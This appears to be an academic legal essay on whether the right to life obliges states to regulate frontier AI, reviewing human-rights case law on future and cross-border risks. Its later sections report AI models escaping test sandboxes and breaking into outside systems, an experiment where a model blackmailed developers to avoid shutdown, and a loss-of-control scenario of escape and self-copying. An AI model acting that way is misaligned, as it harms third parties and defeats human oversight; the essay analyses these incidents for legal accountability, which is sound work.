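The earliest of these complaints, E.H.P. v. Canada, came from Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Between 1945 and 1952 Eldorado Nuclear, a company owned by the Canadian government, dumped radioactive waste there, and residents unknowingly used some of it as fill and building material for their houses. By 1980 a federal regulator had cleared about 400 places, but roughly 200,000 tons remained in eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool. The chair of a local environmental group complained on behalf of herself, future generations and 129 residents who had authorised her to act for them, arguing that radiation above the regulator's limits threatened their lives.

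The Human Rights Committee thought the complaint raised serious issues about the duty to protect life. It accepted that the chair could complain for herself and the 129 residents, and left open whether anyone could complain for future generations. According to Robb's summary in *International Environmental Law Reports*, the case failed in 1982 because nobody had gone to court in Canada, where the residents could have sought injunctions against the owners of the dumps. The chair had explained that they hadn't sued because a lawsuit needed an injury, and injuries from low-level radiation take many years to appear.

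The next complaint failed because of the complainants' own position. The Netherlands had agreed to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles at an air base near Woensdrecht, and finished construction in November 1987. A month later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that cancelled the deployment, so the missiles never arrived. A group of 6,588 Dutch citizens complained that the preparations had made the base a target and so endangered their lives.

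Later complainants have had to meet the test in the UN Human Rights Committee's *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993). A person is a victim only if a state's act or omission has already harmed her enjoyment of a right, or if such harm is imminent. The Committee found that the complainants had not faced an existing or imminent violation of the right to life "specific to each of them", even from nuclear weapons that were actually on Dutch soil. It did not object to the number of complainants, but remarked that the procedure was not designed for public debate about matters such as disarmament.

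The result was the same when France actually exploded nuclear devices. In June 1995 President Chirac announced a series of underground tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived in Tahiti, wanted the UN Human Rights Committee to ask France to wait until an independent commission had found the tests safe. The Committee twice declined, and France carried out six tests. In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Committee found that the two had not substantiated their claim to be under a "real threat". Their lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, since cancers may take 10 to 30 years to develop.

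Bordes and Temeharo had also argued that the tests would crack the atolls further and make an accident "of catastrophic proportions" more likely. The Committee answered that scientists strongly disagreed about this and that it could not tell who was right. A third resident, Noël Narii Tauira, took the dispute to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court. According to europeansources.info, a database on European affairs, the Commission rejected the case because "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, and declined to judge the scientific reports. France pointed out that it had let several independent missions visit the test area, including one led by Jacques Cousteau. Still, both bodies left the islanders to prove a danger that France was much better placed to measure.

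The complaint in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006) challenged the Dutch government's legal opinion that using nuclear weapons would not be unlawful in every case. The complainants thought this opinion put their lives at risk, and they argued that imminence could not mean the same thing for nuclear war as for other dangers. The Committee did not address that argument and applied its 1993 test. A few months later, in *Communication No. 1453/2006* (2006), it rejected a complaint by André Brun, a Frenchman who objected to open-air trials of genetically modified crops, because he had not shown that the trials imminently threatened him.

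H would rely heavily on these decisions, since everyone in M faces the same danger from the laboratory. Counsel for the 6,588 Dutch citizens had warned that the Covenant would become meaningless for large-scale violations if people could not complain of a wrong that also affected thousands of others. The Committee replied that thousands may complain if each is a victim, but that reply doesn't help much when a danger falls on everybody equally.

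But the Committee does not reject every complaint about future harm. It regularly hears complaints from people who fear they will die if a government deports them. The Dutch complainants cited a similar European case, Soering v. the United Kingdom, in which the European Court ruled in 1989 that Britain could not extradite a murder suspect to face years on death row in Virginia. In such cases an official decision sends a known person into danger. A hazardous installation exposes many people to danger but will probably never harm any of them, and the Committee has found no comparable way to treat them as victims.

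### Ten to fifteen years

Two climate complaints got further, because the UN Human Rights Committee examined the right to life on its merits. In 2015 New Zealand deported Ioane Teitiota to Kiribati, a country of low-lying Pacific atolls. He described contaminated wells, ruined crops, deadly fights over land and breached sea walls, and predicted that the country would be uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee (2020) accepted that the rising sea was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable, and that conditions in a country facing submersion may become incompatible with the right to life before the sea covers it.

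Teitiota still lost. The majority reasoned that 10 to 15 years could give Kiribati time, with international help, to protect or relocate its people. It was also reviewing New Zealand's courts for clear error rather than assessing the danger from scratch. Those courts had found no evidence that he would be unable to get drinking water or grow food, or that his situation differed from that of anyone else in Kiribati.

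Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin thought that New Zealand should have had to show that the family would have safe water, since "potable" water can still contain microorganisms dangerous to children. Duncan Laki Muhumuza considered the burden of proof on Teitiota unreasonable. He compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back into a sinking boat on the grounds that there were other passengers on board.

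In Billy v. Australia (2022), the complainants were indigenous residents of four low islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. Australia argued that they were not victims, because the worst effects lay in the future and might never happen. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed, since the sea had already flooded their villages and burial grounds and damaged their gardens. It held that the risk they faced was "more than a theoretical possibility", a phrase it had used since a case from Mauritius in 1981. The islanders met this threshold, which sounds low, through damage they had already suffered.

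The islanders' claim under the right to life failed. The majority found no real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship, and repeated that 10 to 15 years would allow Australia to act. It noted that Australia had already built a wall more than a kilometre long on the island of Boigu. But the islanders won on their rights to home, family life and culture, because their communities had been raising the problem since the 1990s and Australia could not explain why the sea walls had taken so long. Sancin, Arif Bulkan and Marcia Kran would have found a breach of the right to life as well. They objected that the majority had taken its test from Teitiota's case, which concerned what might happen to a deported man in another country, not a state's treatment of its own residents.

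The reasoning about time suits a slow danger such as sea-level rise, where a government can measure the sea each year, build walls and eventually move people. A cracked dam might stand for fifteen years and then fail overnight, so even if it is unlikely to fail soon, the people below it have no comparable chance to escape. M's lawyers would argue that how much warning people will get matters much more than how long the danger may take to materialise. H would answer that it can use those years to make the laboratory safer, but that answer holds only if H is actually doing so.

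The Committee did find a breach of the right to life in Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay (2019). Heavy pesticide spraying near a farming community had made several people ill, and one man had died. Paraguay had failed to enforce its own rules on spraying, and the Committee held that the spraying was a reasonably foreseeable threat to life. It did not require anyone to establish how likely the spraying had been to kill him.

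### From a gunman to a rubbish tip

The European Court of Human Rights set out its test in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and, in 1988, shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that the authorities must act when they know, or ought to know, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals". It found that the police did not have enough evidence of such a risk.

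Read strictly, that test would rule out almost every industrial hazard, because nobody can say in advance whom an explosion will kill. The Court relaxed it in Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004). In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby shacks, killing 39 people, including nine of the applicant's relatives. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court held that states must protect life in any activity that may endanger it, and above all in activities that are dangerous by nature, such as running a waste site. The authorities therefore had to regulate and supervise the tip. The Court counted the risk as "real and immediate" although it had lasted two years and threatened whoever lived there.

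The Dutch Supreme Court took this further in December 2019, when it upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. It read "immediate" to mean that a danger directly threatens the people concerned, so the right to life covers risks that may only materialise in the long term. The European Court has not adopted this interpretation in those terms.

The European Court took a stricter view in Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland (1997). People living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its operating licence. They lost because they had not shown that they faced a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. The case concerned the right to have a court hear a dispute, not the right to life, but it is the closest European precedent for a claim that an operating installation might one day have a catastrophic accident.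 In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article on whether states must regulate AI, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite the case as an example of the restrictive approach they want courts to abandon.

The Court returned to future harm in Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older women and four individual members complained that weak climate policy exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The judges held that the right to life applies only if there is a "real and imminent" risk. In the climate context, they understood this as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in time and substance to the harm. They then decided the case on the right to private and family life and left open whether the right to life applied.

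The four women lost because they did not qualify as victims. Each had to show that she was highly exposed to the effects of climate change and had a pressing need for individual protection, and the judges set this threshold especially high. They observed that none had a critical medical condition that heat would worsen and ordinary precautions could not relieve. The judges let the association proceed because climate change is a common concern of humankind and future generations cannot take part in today's decisions, but they limited this rule to climate change.

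Cannavacciuolo v. Italy, decided in January 2025, is much more favourable to people at risk. For decades criminals and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste across 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta, where about 2.9 million people live. Some of the applicants had cancer, and others had lost relatives to it. Italy argued that they had not proved the pollution caused the illnesses, but the Court did not require that proof. It found a serious, genuine and ascertainable risk to life, and counted it as imminent because the residents had lived with it for so long. It held that Italy had breached the right to life by responding too slowly.

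The Court added that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular person did not remove the duty to protect her, since part of that duty was to investigate the danger. Otherwise a state that neglected to investigate could use its own neglect as a defence. This resolves the complaint the islanders had made about France's tests, and M would quote it if H had never examined what its laboratory was doing.

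H would reply that the Naples residents and the Tahitians faced different kinds of uncertainty. In Naples, everybody knew that toxic waste makes people ill, but nobody could establish whose cancer it had caused. In the Pacific, experts disagreed about whether the accident could happen. The European Court has accepted claims from people who cannot prove that a known hazard injured them, but has not yet done so where the existence of the hazard is in doubt. It also declined to extend its special rule for climate associations to the associations that had joined the Naples case, and refused to hear them. It rejected applicants who lived outside the listed municipalities as well. A resident of M would therefore need something like an official map showing that her home is in the danger area.

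### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The usual wording comes from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a UN conference adopted in 1992. It refers to "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation", so it covers only the environment and does not require protection at any cost. Later treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety include the same idea.

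It is uncertain whether the precautionary principle binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body avoided the question in a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef. In 2010, in Argentina's case against Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret the treaty between them but refused to make Uruguay prove that the mill was safe. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend towards" making the principle part of customary law. Governments that dislike the principle, including the United States, prefer to speak of a precautionary "approach", and General Comment 36 uses that softer word.

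Critics also think the principle gives no clear guidance. Withholding a new vaccine protects people from unknown side effects but exposes them to the disease, so a cautious government could justify either approving or withholding it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the principle, taken seriously, forbids both regulation and inaction. It is more useful when waiting could cause irreversible harm, such as deaths, and acting would only impose a burden that the government could later lift, such as a ban.

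Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law, so it binds states even without a treaty or customary rule. They combine it with the right to life and conclude that states must regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens human survival. They also cite Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment 36 and warned that a state that ignores the causes of a danger will act too late to prevent the harm.

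Those who invoke the right to life against foreign AI risk rely on human rights decisions that support a narrower conclusion. They cite Billy v. Australia to show that a threat need not be imminent, since the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee treated that delay as a reason to find no breach of the right to life. Their European cases concern methane at a waste site, a reservoir above a Russian town, and a Romanian gold mine that used cyanide and whose dam broke in 2000. These hazards were well understood. In the Romanian case, Tătar v. Romania (2009), a father and son could not prove that the mine had aggravated the son's asthma, but they won because the state had not properly assessed the risk or informed the public.

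M does not need the claim about general principles, because precaution can form part of due diligence. The seabed judges held in 2011 that a state fails to take due care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the same test to the right to life in its 2017 opinion, but its rule still covers only activities that could cause severe and irreversible damage to the environment. A plausible indication is more than conjecture but less than proof, and might be an expert report like the one on the Istanbul tip or an accident at a similar plant elsewhere.

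### What a probability would add

Engineers and safety regulators would quantify the danger, which courts have hardly ever done. Suppose, with invented figures for the hazard, that an installation has a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill a tenth of M's population. Each resident's yearly chance of dying from it is 0.001 multiplied by 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, about four times the yearly risk of dying on the roads in Britain. Over eighty years, each resident's risk would be about 0.8%, and the chance of the disaster happening would be nearly 8%.

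In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, suggested that the highest annual risk of death imposed on the public for society's benefit should be 1 in 10,000, and that the limit for workers should be 1 in 1,000. It considers risks below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The invented hazard is therefore exactly at the limit for the public.

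The risk looks much worse by the agency's standard for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. If M has ten million people, the disaster would kill a million and be five times as likely as the standard allows. So a regulator might tolerate the risk to any one resident, but not the risk to the country. International complaint procedures mostly deal with individual residents, who each have to show what a state has done to them.

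In a country of ten million, a polluting factory that reliably kills one resident in 10,000 every year would cause a thousand deaths annually, the same as the invented hazard's average over a very long period. The factory would soon produce medical records, bereaved families and applicants like those from Naples. The rare disaster would produce no victims until the year it killed a million people, and a judgment then would come too late to save them.

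Judges have reasons for not working with probabilities. In most right-to-life cases someone has already died, and the question is what officials knew and whether they responded reasonably. In Öneryıldız the Court did not have to estimate how likely the explosion had been in 1991, because it could rely on the experts' warning and the officials' inaction. Estimates for rare events depend on models that the two sides will dispute, and the Human Rights Committee has no laboratory or engineers to settle the disagreement. Choosing an acceptable level of danger is also partly a political decision, and the Committee's remark about disarmament suggests that it prefers to leave such choices to governments.

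A court can avoid that choice by holding a state to its own limits. In Fadeyeva v. Russia (2005), a woman living beside a steelworks in Cherepovets could not prove that its fumes had caused her illness. The European Court still found a breach of her right to private life and home, partly because the pollution had exceeded Russia's legal limits for years. The Port Hope residents had a similar argument, since radiation in their town exceeded the level Canada's regulator had approved.

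## Would these tests cover the dangers of frontier AI?

Judges and treaty bodies developed these tests in cases about pollution, policing, weapons and rescue at sea. Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make the fullest attempt to apply them to AI in their article. They consider the worst case, in which people lose control of an AI system and humanity dies out, and conclude that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI to prevent this.

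### The argument for a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues combine the duty to protect life with the precautionary principle, which they think now covers human health as well as the environment. The duty to protect life can apply even when the threat doesn't come from a person. In Budayeva v. Russia (2008), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia should have protected a town from mudslides. Druzin and colleagues infer that a state must also protect people from an AI system that no human controls. Nobody knows how likely such a system is, but under the precautionary principle that uncertainty would not excuse the state from acting.

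They make a separate argument about AI that a government builds itself. A killing is arbitrary if it is out of proportion to its aim, and no medical or military aim could justify human extinction. This argument doesn't help M, because a private company runs the laboratory in H.

The article sets its threshold for risk too low. It starts from general agreement that the probability of extinction is "non-zero", which is true of many things that no government regulates. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a risk to be more than a theoretical possibility, and the seabed judges looked for plausible indications of risk. The article also cites stronger evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A court might accept that as a plausible indication, but the researchers were giving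 an opinion about AI as a whole, whereas the experts in Istanbul had warned about a particular rubbish tip.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove their products safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the information. Judge Weeramantry made a similar point in 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against France's nuclear tests at the International Court of Justice. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle does not yet have enough international support. A weaker reading, under which a state may restrict a product before the science is settled without breaking trade rules, is much better established. That reading protects a government that wants to regulate AI, but M's complaint is that H does not want to regulate it.

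Critics of AI regulation object to its cost. The article quotes McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain but its existential risks are not, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Sunstein, who otherwise criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

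The objection is harder to answer when the benefits include saving lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company, and has an interest in saying so. But if he is right, a government that delayed AI would also be risking lives, some of them in M. This is a good reason not to stop AI development altogether, but hardly a reason to let a laboratory run dangerous tests without proper containment.

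An earlier version of the argument, posted on an internet forum in 2023, was that the United States was breaching Article 6 of the Covenant by failing to regulate companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The main evidence was a White House research plan from the same year, which listed existential risk from such AI among the long-term risks. The plan shows that the American government knew people were worried, but not that the danger was real. The evidence offered for the danger itself was mostly public reaction to ChatGPT.

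### The step across the border

Druzin and colleagues deal with jurisdiction in one paragraph. They write that responsibility for cross-border harm "clearly" extends to any threat to life that originates in a state's territory, including AI development. They cite paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, Yassin v. Canada, and the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion. They also cite Osman, which did not concern cross-border harm, since everyone involved was in London.

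The paragraph does not mention Banković or Duarte Agostinho, the two cases in which the European Court rejected this kind of jurisdiction. The Court decided Duarte Agostinho in April 2024, and the article discusses events as late as January 2025.

Under the Covenant, the omission matters little because the European Court's reading of its own treaty does not bind the UN Human Rights Committee. Under the European Convention, the step fails on current case law. The step is therefore clear mainly to bodies with little power over the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers work.

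This matters less for the article's conclusion than for M's claim. Human extinction would also kill H's residents, so H might have to regulate AI against that danger even if it owed foreigners nothing.

### What can a host government foresee?

Much of the evidence on foreseeability dates from 2026, after the article appeared. In July OpenAI (2026), the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced some of the models' usual restraints to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The models broke in to get the answers to the test. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and expected such intrusions to become more common.

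Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. One victim was a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, which the first review had missed, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. According to Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents.

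After these reports, a host state can't plausibly say that nobody could have expected a model to leave a test and enter a stranger's computers. The reports are much weaker evidence of a danger to life, since neither company reported deaths, injuries or the loss of an essential service.

They are also weak evidence that AI systems are turning against people. Anthropic's models had instructions saying they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models' aims would differ from what their developers intended. But Anthropic is assessing its own mistake, and one of its models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The distinction matters a great deal for a claim about loss of control, but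 hardly at all for a claim about an accident, because a state must supervise careless operators as well as dangerous machines.

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned of future risks including loss of control and the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and called on developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly. He also wrote that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

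Such a warning is awkward for H because it comes from an operator of the hazardous activity. If the forecast is right, it also reverses the reasoning in Teitiota and Billy that 10 to 15 years was long enough for a government to respond. H would reply that this is one executive's prediction about an industry, and Amodei himself mentions that people accuse his company of hype and of wanting regulation that would favour it. A court would probably treat the warning as a reason for H to investigate, but not as proof of what an investigation would find.

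The best evidence for H comes from outside reviewers. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR, a group that evaluates frontier AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light. It relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

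H could use this review to argue that the models of July 2026 did not expose anyone in M to a real risk of catastrophe. The review is little help with the next model, because the main reason for the low estimate disappears as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI automating AI research. A government that relied on the finding of low risk would have to keep checking whether it still held.

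Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 with a further warning. In this speech, *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) said he shared the industry's concern that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". His examples were AI that escapes its testing environment and AI that blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. The escapes happened, but the blackmail remark appears to refer to an Anthropic experiment with a fictional executive in a simulated company, according to Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a ‘Handful of Men’ Have ‘Almost Unlimited’*.

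The speech makes it harder for any government to claim that it had not heard of the danger. But it is not independent evidence of the danger, because Türk relied on what people in the industry had said. His passage on AI was a political appeal to the countries that host AI to agree on red lines, not an interpretation of the Covenant. Türk does not sit on the Human Rights Committee, and the passage did not mention the right to life or accuse any state of violating it.

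A government may not know what a company knows. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon 2026) recounts that OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its internal teams had noticed an agent on the internet in May, about two months before the company disclosed the break-in. H could say that no official knew anything in May. However, the European Court held in the Naples case that a state cannot rely on uncertainty it ought to have investigated, though that case concerned Italy's own residents.

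Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in as an example of AI evading human control when they introduced a bill on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill, drafted before the break-in was disclosed, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But developers would have to report only certain serious events, and only if these happened outside structured testing, so officials might still not hear about a similar accident.

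### A test that shuts down hospitals abroad

Suppose the laboratory in H is testing how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks. The model reaches the internet and shuts down hospitals and ambulance services across M for two days, and some patients die. Türk's office named disruption to services and communications among the risks of AI, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

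H plainly controls the source, in the sense that the Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child use. It can set rules for such tests and stop one that breaks them. The United States used a similar power shortly after Anthropic released two new models in June 2026. Domino and Weedon report that an export control directive led the company to suspend access to its models, and that the government later lifted the restrictions. The government cited national security, not the lives of foreigners, but it would be using the same power if it acted to protect them.

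It may be less obvious which state hosts the source. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute of Mythos 5, a model built by Anthropic, an American company. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute chose the test conditions and had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

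If such a test had killed people in M, both countries might owe duties under paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, and Britain's would be easier to establish. The institute is part of the British government, so M could also rely on Britain's duty to respect life and on paragraph 63, which covers a state's own activities. Even the claim against Britain would probably fail under the European Convention, because the Court's exception for people outside a state's physical control is for intentional killing.

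The harm would be direct on most readings of the word. No other person's decision comes between the test and the deaths, and a model is not a legal person whose choices could relieve the laboratory of responsibility. H might blame the hospitals for poor security, but that would not make the harm less direct, just as badly built houses in the valley would not make the flood less direct if the dam upstream of the border broke.

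The intrusion has been foreseeable since July 2026. Foreseeing the deaths also requires inferring that a model that enters systems nobody chose as targets may enter some that keep people alive. That does not seem a large step when the test is meant to find out how much damage the model can do.

After the outage, the victims would be easy to identify, and their relatives could bring claims. Before it, no one in M could show that her own hospital was in more danger than any other, so no one would count as a victim under the UN Human Rights Committee's case law on nuclear weapons. Although an accident is the case that best satisfies the tests for jurisdiction, an individual complaint would therefore probably come too late to prevent one.

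### A released model in the hands of a killer

In the second case, a company in H releases a model, and a terrorist group in a third country uses it to help make a pathogen that kills people in M. H's control depends on how the company distributes the model. If the model runs only on the company's servers, H can order the company to close the group's account. If the company publishes the trained model's files, anyone can copy and alter them, and neither the company nor H can take them back. M's lawyers would then have to challenge H's decision to allow publication, because H lost control once the files were published.

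The main obstacle is directness, because a third party makes the decision to kill. H would argue that it is no more responsible than a state whose factories make kitchen knives that murderers use abroad. M's best reply is to cite the deportation cases, in which a state may be responsible for harm inflicted by foreign officials or criminals. But those cases require the harm to be a necessary consequence of the state's decision, and a terrorist attack is not a necessary consequence of releasing a model that most people use for ordinary work.

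The German Constitutional Court's Ramstein judgment also allows for a duty when another party makes the decision, but only if there are weighty indications of systematic violations. M would need comparable evidence about the model. If the group could have found the same help in a textbook, the deaths would probably have happened anyway, and the causal link would fail. If the company's own tests had shown that the model could guide an amateur through steps that normally require an expert, and H had still allowed the release, M's case would be much stronger. The Inter-American Court's 2025 opinion might also help, since it covers states that "contributed" to a harm, but it was about greenhouse gases.

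This kind of misuse is clearly foreseeable in general terms. Amodei names it, and Anthropic has set a threshold for models that could help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. American officials justified the June restrictions by citing a possible way around a model's safeguards that could give users access to cyberattack abilities, though Anthropic disputed this. Having given that justification, the United States could hardly argue that criminal misuse of released models is unforeseeable.

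H could still rely on the words "reasonably foreseen" in paragraph 21 and argue that it did not know of this particular plot. In Fadeyeva, the European Court held Russia to its own pollution limits, and M might ask a court to hold H to a safety threshold in the same way. This argument would work best if H had written the threshold into law, because a company's threshold does not bind the state and the company can change it.

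Here too, the victims would be easy to identify after the attack. M would find it harder in this case than in the others to prove that H caused the deaths, even though governments have already restricted AI models to prevent misuse.

### Loss of control

In the third case, the one Druzin and colleagues have in mind, a model spreads beyond its developers' reach and its actions threaten people everywhere. By then H has no control over the model, so a court would have to judge H by what it could have done earlier, just as it would judge the operator of a collapsed dam by the repairs the operator failed to make.

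H would probably add that stopping its own laboratory would not have saved M, because a competitor in another country would soon have built a similar system. The Committee on the Rights of the Child rejected that kind of excuse in Sacchi. The excuse is weaker still for AI in one respect, because a single laboratory could conceivably cause the whole catastrophe, whereas Argentina's emissions alone could not have caused the children's harm.

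The harm would be less clearly direct than in the first case, because the model would have to escape, copy itself, obtain enough computing power and defeat people's attempts to stop it. H would compare this to the long chain of effects that troubled the European Court in the Portuguese climate case. M could answer that even a long chain is direct if every link follows from the behaviour of one system and no independent person has to decide anything. A longer chain does make the outcome harder to foresee, though, because each step may fail.

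In the 2026 incidents, models left test environments and entered outside systems, so the early links in the causal chain are no longer purely theoretical. But OpenAI described its models as focused on a narrow testing goal, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Experts still disagree about the later links, as they did about the cracking of the atolls when the Tahitians complained about French nuclear tests.

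On this evidence, a court could reasonably hold that H must investigate the danger and guard against it, because plausible indications of danger are enough to require care. But it would have trouble finding that the mid-2026 models had exposed M's people to a real risk of death, given what the METR reviewers concluded.

The victim requirement is the test least suited to the dangers of frontier AI. Everyone on earth would face the same danger, so nobody could show the UN Human Rights Committee that the threat was specific to her, even if the combined risk to everyone was intolerable, as in the numerical example of the rare disaster.

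The European Court's special rule for climate associations would suit this case much better, since its concern for future generations applies even more strongly if there may be none. But the Court has confined the rule to climate change. If humanity did go extinct, no one would be left to bring a claim. H's own residents might have more success in H's courts, where nobody could object that they live abroad, but they too would have to satisfy those courts' rules on who may sue.

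### The objection about present harms

Some people in the human rights field think this discussion draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In September 2026 Domino and Weedon complained that imagined catastrophes had dominated the debate on AI risk, and asked what AI was doing "right now" to people, communities and their rights. They think the debate treats risk as a property of models, and so as a technical problem for laboratories and their experts to define and manage, which moves questions of accountability and remedy to the margins. They point out that an independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident described several human decisions that had contributed to it, while the headlines were about rogue agents.

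A supporter of M's claim can accept much of this. The claim is about accountability, because it depends on whether H's government did its duty and does not leave the matter to the laboratory. It would also rely on the kind of human decisions that Domino and Weedon want people to examine, such as who approved a test and who checked that the environment was closed.

The two concerns also need not compete. In the same passage of his speech, Türk asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. Catastrophe also does not seem to have crowded out other subjects among human rights lawyers, at least in 2024. Sancin (2024), who had dissented in Teitiota's case as a member of the Human Rights Committee, wrote in *Agora* that AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks" to human rights. That article introduced a set of papers on AI and the right to life, which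 covered autonomous weapons, humanitarian aid, space, and the workers and raw materials behind AI hardware.

The objection is more persuasive about politics than about law. A government that regards AI mainly as a catastrophic threat may handle it as a matter of national security, with little explanation. Domino and Weedon note that the June restrictions came without a clear process or standard of evidence. Such secrecy would also make it harder for M to prove its case, because M can't show that H failed to take care unless it knows what H did.

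Claims about present harms also have an advantage in court, because there are already victims. Suppose an AI system that a company runs from H gives dangerous medical advice to patients in M, and some of them die. Their families would not have to prove that a future disaster was likely or that they faced more danger than their neighbours. They would still have to show that the patients were under H's jurisdiction. If a court accepted that, it would have decided the question of jurisdiction that a later claim about catastrophe would also raise, but not how much proof of a future danger is enough.

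## What would the duty require of states that host or supply frontier AI?

If a court accepted that the people of M are under H's jurisdiction and that the danger from the laboratory is serious enough to matter, H would have to take the care that a responsible government takes over a dangerous activity. It would not have to guarantee their safety, so the case would depend on what H did before the accident and in the hours after it. Courts have described this care in detail for waste sites, oil fields, canals and greenhouse gases, but not for AI laboratories. In June 2026 the UN human rights office applied the same standard to AI.

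### How much care is enough

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that a state's precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and that what counts as adequate may change with new scientific knowledge. The duty binds both rich and poor states, though the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 climate opinion that states with greater capabilities must do more.

According to the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the judges in that opinion also measured risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and demanded more care as either rises. They gave no formula. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would presumably call for a great deal of care, but the opinion does not settle how much more care it would call for than a likely chance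 of killing ten.

For climate change, the judges called the standard "stringent" and wanted states to do their utmost. They based this on indisputable evidence of universal and urgent risks, whereas the evidence about AI catastrophe is heavily disputed. M can therefore rely more safely on the sliding scale itself, and on the rule that a state fails in due diligence if it ignores plausible indications of serious or irreversible harm, than on the stringent standard.

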